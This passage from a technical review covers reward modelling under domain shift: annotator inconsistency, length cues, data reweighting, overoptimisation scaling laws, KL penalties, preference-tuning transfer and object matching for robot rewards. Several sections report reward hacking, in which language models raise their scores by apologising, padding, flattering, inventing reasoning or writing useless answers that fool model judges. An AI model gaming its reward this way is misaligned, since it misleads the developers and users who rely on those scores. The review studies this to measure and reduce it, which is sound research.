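Such a study would also have to measure how often people disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. If the two choices were independent, even a perfect model of these people would predict a single choice correctly at most 80% of the time. The sample is small, and the responses differed in how they used stored personal information, so the figure may not apply to other comparisons.

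Anthropic's data shows signs of similar inconsistency. In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model trained on all the human labels still contradicted 25% of them, and reversing those labels improved the language model trained on them. Some of the reversed labels may have been sincere minority preferences. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that the two responses in a pair are much more alike in Anthropic's data than in other datasets, which probably makes it harder to choose between them.

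Random errors in the target labels lower every model's score and shrink the gaps between models, so they can't explain why a source-trained model does worse than a target-trained one. If a fifth of the test labels were wrong at random, each gap would shrink to 60% of its true size, and a measured loss of 12 points would correspond to a loss of 20 points on correct labels.

### Length and other surface cues

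A preference for length does not explain why reward models transfer badly between the helpfulness datasets. The preferred response is the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs in all three datasets, so learning to favour length would help a model slightly on each. Always choosing the longer response would get about 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs right, slightly more than the Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels gets.

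The length cue reverses for harmlessness, where the preferred response is usually shorter. A reward model that had learned from helpfulness data to prefer longer responses would start at a disadvantage there. But always choosing the shorter response would get at most 66% of RAIL pairs right, while trained models reach 91%.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence on which response people preferred in Anthropic's data. More toxic responses were more likely to be rejected, but preferred and rejected responses overlapped heavily in toxicity. These are averages for single features, so they don't rule out a reward model that combines several weak cues.

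### Adapting with a few thousand labels

A developer who can collect some target labels does not need to know which kind of shift caused the drop in performance. One option is to use those labels to decide how much weight to give each source comparison. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, calculated how the loss on a small target set would change if each source comparison counted slightly more in training. They raised the weights of comparisons that would lower the loss and lowered the weights of the rest. A simple function of the text's features can predict these weights, so new comparisons don't need the full calculation.

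Their source data were 155,577 votes from Arena. Their target was science, mathematics and coding, and they used 6,796 labelled comparisons from it to set the weights. On separate target comparisons, reweighting lowered the loss by 15%, to 0.578. The unweighted loss was therefore about 0.68, barely better than the 0.69 a model would get by giving every response a 50% chance of being preferred. The best method that only discarded unhelpful comparisons reached 0.619. Wang and colleagues had used their discriminator gate to show on images that target labels can identify harmful source data, and this result extends the idea to preferences. However, the weights cannot be negative, so the method can ignore a source comparison with the wrong label but cannot reverse the label.

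The other option is to train on the target labels. *GRAM* starts from a reward model that reads two responses together and outputs "A" or "B" instead of scoring each one. The model first learns to write both responses to a prompt, using 400,000 unlabelled pairs, and then learns from labelled general comparisons. After training on a further 3,000 labelled comparisons of summaries, it scored 75.6%, against 77.8% for a reward model trained on 92,000.

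The small sample was enough only because of the first stage. Without it, a reward model trained on even 5,000 labelled comparisons of summaries did only a little better than chance. The general data also included summaries, since the researchers had to filter them out for another experiment, so GRAM had already been trained on examples from the domain. Still, a developer who already has a general reward model may need only a few thousand comparisons, much as an hour of transcribed video was enough to adapt a speech recogniser trained on thousands of hours of other speech.

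GRAM's format also helps before any adaptation. The table shows percent accuracy for versions built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and preference data.

| Reward model | Same dataset | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each response separately | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Chooses between the two | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |

The conventional reward model beat the simple choosing model on the source dataset but lost to it on both of the others. A developer who compared them only on held-out source data would have picked the one that transferred worse.

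### Learning preferences from examples in the prompt

Retraining for every new group of people is expensive. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*) instead included a few of a new person's choices in a trained model's input and had it predict the next choice without changing its parameters.

A vector θ describes each person by the weight they give to each feature of a response. If φ is the difference between the features of two responses, the person prefers the first with probability σ(φ·θ), as in the Bradley–Terry model. A simplified one-layer transformer provably can't predict correctly for every new θ from choices alone, however many it receives.

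The difficulty arises even with one feature. Suppose φ is always 1. Someone with a θ of 1 chooses the first response 73% of the time, and someone with a θ of 4 chooses it 98% of the time. The network averages each person's choices, counting the first response as +1 and the second as −1, which gives 0.46 for the first person and 0.96 for the second. It then multiplies the average by a fixed number. A multiplier of 2.16 recovers the first θ exactly but gives 2.09 for the second, which implies a probability of 89% instead of 98%. With several features, the same distortion can change which response the network predicts.

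Sun and colleagues' remedy is to record how long each choice takes, because people usually decide faster when their preference is strong. Under a standard model of decision-making, the average choice divided by the average time equals 2φ·θ, which is proportional to θ, so a fixed multiplier works for everyone.

The experiments testing this used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. On simulated people unlike those in training, accuracy rose from 69.4% to 87.5% when the model also received response times. On real choices between pairs of foods by 42 people, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples from each new group, and from 58.1% to 60.5% with four.

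Sun and colleagues call adaptation from choices alone fundamentally impossible, a stronger claim than their theorem supports. Ordinary logistic regression can recover θ from enough choices if they vary along every feature, so the limit comes from the simplified network. A deeper network might overcome it, although GPT-2 did not in these tests.

The food experiment was also easier than judging text. The features were the participants' own earlier ratings of each food, so the model had direct information about what each person liked. Nobody has such ratings for the features of a legal or medical answer. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to collect reliably. For long answers, much of the response time would be spent reading.

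## Preference tuning in one domain, use in another

Unlike a sentiment classifier, which has no effect on the reviews it classifies, a reward model affects its own inputs. As developers train a language model to raise the reward model's score, the language model's responses drift away from those that the annotators compared, and a change of subject adds to this shift.

### Why a few errors matter so much

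If a reward model greatly overrates one response in a thousand, its accuracy on a fixed test set hardly drops. But if a language model writes 1,000 responses and the reward model picks the best, there is a 63% chance that at least one is overrated, and that one may well be picked. Reinforcement learning also makes such responses more common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly, so a language model could raise its reward just by apologising. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padding, flattery and made-up reasoning among the other common results.

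The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the original language model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π is the probability the language model now gives the response, and π₀ is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning. If training has made a response 20 times as likely and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3. The average of ln(π/π₀) over the model's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of drift.

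Stiennon and colleagues used the KL penalty to stop the language model from settling on one kind of response and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model learned from. Domain adaptation normally changes a model to suit the target domain, whereas the KL penalty keeps the target domain close to the source.

### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the language model drifts. They needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy.

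The proxy's score generally kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-N sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method, and this β is different from the one in the penalty. For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, picking the best of about 150 responses would give a d of 2 and the maximum gain of 1.0. Picking the best of 22,000 would give a d of 3 and a gain of only 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it also held when they tested it with N up to 60,000.

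Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. If the noise had a third of the gold score's variance, for example, the gold score would rise three quarters as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to responses outside the proxy's training distribution. This is pure covariate shift, since the gold model's labelling rule never changed.

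The KL penalty made the gold score level off sooner, as stopping early would, but did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the original model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Their formula suggests that new labels would help more than the penalty. Under some simplifying assumptions, covering the same distance d in k rounds, and training a new reward model for each, adds βd ln k to the final gold score.

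### Later work on overoptimisation

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and similar methods can overoptimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods' results when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much drift a given amount of preference data can support. They proved that, in a simplified model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. A developer should therefore let K grow about as fast as ln M. If the gain is proportional to √ln M, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises it by only about a quarter.

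They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy reached followed √ln M closely and clearly did not grow in proportion to M or √M. For the smallest proxy, however, ln M fitted almost as well as √ln M. The tests used best-of-N sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, and we don't yet know whether the law holds for reinforcement learning or for human labels.

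The theory also includes the share of compared responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If only 1% are relevant, 300,000 comparisons support about as much gain as 3,000 that are all relevant. The theory therefore predicts that a change of domain loses only about a fifth of the gain. This estimate may be too low, because the theory assumes that the reward model gives every unfamiliar response an average score, while a real reward model may give one a high score with high confidence.

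Using a language model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters that learned from a larger gold judge. When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, every language model trained on those scores ended up scoring high with its own judge and low with the gold judge. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty or rubrics written by the gold judge.

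When judges reasoned before scoring, the language model learned to exploit the gold judge as well. The gold judge's scores kept rising too, which made the reasoning judges seem much better, but Liu and colleagues read the responses and found that they did not do what the user had asked. One such model won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark that uses a different judge, so useless answers can get high scores from one model judge, or even two.

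Researchers now disagree about the KL penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents it as a typical part of training on human feedback. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that some recent large-scale training omits it. Its examples come from training models to reason, where rules can often check the answer and the model has less to exploit in the reward. It also argues that limiting how far the model drifts does not correct a wrong reward, because the model still maximises that reward, just over a smaller range of responses.

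*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the original model in it with the current one. This worked better than a fixed penalty or one that weakened over time. Developers could also re-adapt the reward model during training, as Wu and Choudhury did with DIAL.

### Five objectives and three transfers

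Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tuned language models in one domain and tested them in another. Using two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, they compared five preference-tuning objectives with plain fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example responses.

Two of the objectives, PPO and GRPO, train a reward model and use it to score new responses. GRPO compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. The other three learn directly from a fixed set of responses. DPO needs pairs of responses, KTO needs only a good or bad label for each response, and ORPO combines imitation and preference learning in one stage.

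The three transfers went from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from requests about cybercrime to requests about violence. For summaries and questions, a small language model, GPT-5-nano, compared each response with a human-written reference. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5-nano chose the tuned model's response. For the safety transfer, an automatic moderation service classified each response as safe or unsafe.

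The table shows Llama's win rates for summaries.

| Method | Trained on Reddit, tested on Reddit | Trained on Reddit, tested on news | Trained on pseudo-labelled news, tested on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 59.6 | 36.1 | 83.4 |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 78.5 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | 83.0 |
| ORPO | 61.0 | 35.3 | 82.4 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 80.2 |

After training on Reddit data with PPO, the remaining objective, the win rate was 44.3% on Reddit and 59.7% on news. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the low Reddit score partly to PPO's known instability.

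They conclude that GRPO avoids specialising too much in the source domain, because its win rate fell by only 3.8 points between Reddit and news, while DPO's fell by 31.8. But the two did about equally well on news. GRPO's drop was smaller because it had gained less on Reddit, and a smaller drop would be no advantage to a developer who needs news summaries. DPO's result was also fragile, since two versions that differed only in whether plain fine-tuning on Reddit came first won 58.1% and 38.3% on news.

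Human-written news summaries helped even without preference labels for news. Fine-tuning alone on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries gave a 57.3% win rate on news. Adding DPO on the Reddit preferences raised this to 68.5%, the best result for Llama without pseudo-labels. This is the study's clearest evidence that preferences about Reddit summaries can improve news summaries. But the benefit depended heavily on the method, since the other objectives added at most about 3 points to the same starting model.

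### Where the pseudo-labels came from

Sagae and Tsujii used their own source-trained parsers to label the target text, but Karouzos and colleagues used an outside teacher, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. This larger model, which its developers had already tuned, wrote three responses to each target prompt. Karouzos and colleagues treated every non-empty response as preferred to the human reference, without comparing the two. For plain fine-tuning, they used the teacher's responses as examples to imitate.

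This training did not use the human preferences from the source domain. The 83% win rate therefore shows how much a small model can learn from a large one that got its preferences elsewhere, not how well preferences about Reddit summaries transfer to news. Preference learning wasn't necessary, since plain imitation had the highest win rate. Using only a tenth of the teacher's summaries worked equally well, with a win rate of 83.7%.

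The safety transfer is an even clearer case. Untuned Llama gave safe responses to 32.9% of the requests about violence. GRPO raised this to 39.5% with a reward model trained on cybercrime comparisons, and to 95.6% with one trained on pseudo-labels. The teacher was prompted to decline harmful requests, so the pseudo-labels contained an explicit safety policy that the cybercrime comparisons lacked.

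The GRPO model trained on cybercrime comparisons was safe on only 43.9% of cybercrime requests, so it had little refusal to carry over to violence. The annotators had marked which of two responses was safer, and the one they chose may still have been harmful. Karouzos and colleagues nevertheless take the poor results of source-only training as confirmation that refusing cybercrime requests does not carry over to violence.

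To separate the teacher's influence from that of the news text, Karouzos and colleagues had the same teacher summarise Reddit posts and fine-tuned Llama on those summaries. Its win rate on news was 44.2%, compared with 36.1% after training on human Reddit summaries and 83.4% after training on the teacher's news summaries. So Llama needed examples from the target domain as well as a good teacher.

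The cooking questions left less room for adaptation. Untuned Llama already won 61.4% of comparisons with the human answers, DPO on engineering data won 61.5%, and DPO on pseudo-labels won 75.5%. The untuned and engineering-tuned models had nearly equal win rates but answered in different styles. When someone asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the engineering-tuned model wrote mostly about sticking, smoke and fire. When the judge was told to penalise answers that would be out of place on a cooking forum, that model's win rate fell to 57.6%, while the win rate of the model tuned on pseudo-labels rose to 79.0%.

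### What the win rates measure

In a separate check, GPT-5-nano preferred the teacher's summaries to the human references in 96.5% of 200 news pairs. Karouzos and colleagues treat this as evidence that the pseudo-labels are good, but GPT-5-nano also judged the final results. A student that perfectly imitated the human summaries would win about 50% of comparisons with them, while a perfect imitator of the teacher would win about 96.5%. Llama won 54.9% after fine-tuning on human news summaries and 83.4% after fine-tuning on the teacher's. Successful imitation would produce this pattern whether or not human readers preferred the teacher's style.

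Karouzos and colleagues compared the judge, GPT-5-nano, with people only on the engineering and cooking questions. Three volunteers judged 60 pairs of answers from each forum. Leaving out ties, they agreed with GPT-5-nano between 62% and 80% of the time, and with each other 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking. The judge's choices on those questions therefore probably reflect, at least in part, what ordinary readers find helpful.

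The check doesn't rule out a bias towards the teacher's style. The volunteer who agreed with the judge on 80% of cooking pairs had a kappa of only 0.30, which implies about 71% agreement by chance, because both usually chose the same side. The samples were small, and the volunteers needed no expertise in either subject. Above all, the check didn't cover the news summaries, which had the largest gain. The paper cites earlier studies that compared model judges with people on summaries, but the judge in those studies was GPT-4.

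The human references also set a low standard. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference summary in the same dataset, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked. People might therefore prefer the teacher's summaries too, and 83% could be close to the figure human judges would give, but a summary can beat these references without being good.

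Stiennon and colleagues had tested the same transfer in 2020 with human judges. They trained a language model on people's preferences about Reddit summaries, but not on any news summaries. Labellers rated its news summaries nearly as highly as the reference summaries. At similar lengths, it also nearly matched a model fine-tuned on news summaries. These ratings are evidence of some transfer from Reddit to news, but they can't confirm the much larger gains from pseudo-labels.

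The kind of exploitation Liu and colleagues found is less of a worry here, because Karouzos and colleagues trained none of their models on GPT-5-nano's scores. The summaries they print as examples are readable, if monotonous. A blind test in which people compared the pseudo-labelled model's news summaries with those from the model that won 68.5% would show how much of the difference matters to readers.

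### Less variety

To measure variety, Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and scored how much the summaries differed in meaning, with 0 for no difference. Plain fine-tuning scored 0.46 with Reddit data, 0.30 with human news summaries and 0.07 with pseudo-labels. DPO, KTO and ORPO also scored 0.07 or 0.08 with pseudo-labels. Variety in wording fell as well.

Summaries of the same article should largely agree, so some loss of variety is harmless or even good. Similarity between summaries of different articles is more worrying. After DPO on pseudo-labels, Llama summarised articles about food fads, a Greek island and football rules with the same sequence of phrases, beginning "The article discusses". About 10% of its summaries followed this template, compared with 0.2% of the human references. The teacher's rate was 10.5%, so the student seems to have learned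 the template from the teacher without using it more often.

GRPO lost much less variety. With pseudo-labels, its variety score was 0.25, more than three times that of plain fine-tuning, while its win rate was only 3 points lower. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that GRPO keeps more variety because it learns from the student's own responses and the KL penalty keeps the student near its starting point. If so, the penalty may be worth keeping to preserve variety, even where it does little to stop overoptimisation.

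### Matching new situations to familiar ones

Research on robots suggests another way to avoid scoring unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The robot may learn a reward for packing paintbrushes, even though the person wanted it to pack art supplies. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) keeps the learned reward unchanged and maps the objects in each new scene to objects the reward was trained on.

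The language model GPT-4o first compares the person's demonstrations with the robot's default movements and infers the unstated purpose behind the difference. It then matches each new object to a training object that serves the same purpose, or marks it as irrelevant. If the purpose is to pack art supplies, modelling clay counts as a paintbrush and a toothbrush does not. The reward function scores the scene as if it contained the training objects, so it needs no retraining.

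Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects. The reward had to predict which of two movements a person would prefer. GIFT did better than matching objects by appearance, by the similarity of their descriptions, or by GPT-4o's common sense without the inferred purpose. It beat the next best method by 7% on the two simpler tasks and by 20% on packing a bag and filling a drawer. But the "human" preferences came from a programmed reward, so the simulations did not test whether the inferred purpose matched what real people wanted.

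The paper also bounds the error that matching introduces, but the bound compares the translated score with the score the learned reward would have given the new scene directly. The paper says this direct score may be arbitrary or misleading, so a small difference between the two doesn't show that the translated score is right.

Inferring a purpose adds information that the demonstrations lack, much as a developer does by telling a reward model to ignore length, but the inference can be wrong. Packing a paintbrush and a sketchbook fits the purpose of packing art supplies, but packing only a paintbrush could also fit the purpose of packing painting supplies, which would exclude modelling clay. GIFT does not estimate its confidence or ask the person when the purpose is unclear, though Amin and colleagues suggest both as future work.

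The tests of GIFT also applied very little optimisation pressure. In the physical experiments, the robot chose among sets of four movements. A language model trained against a similar score would produce many thousands of responses, and training would favour any that the matching step wrongly matched to a good one.
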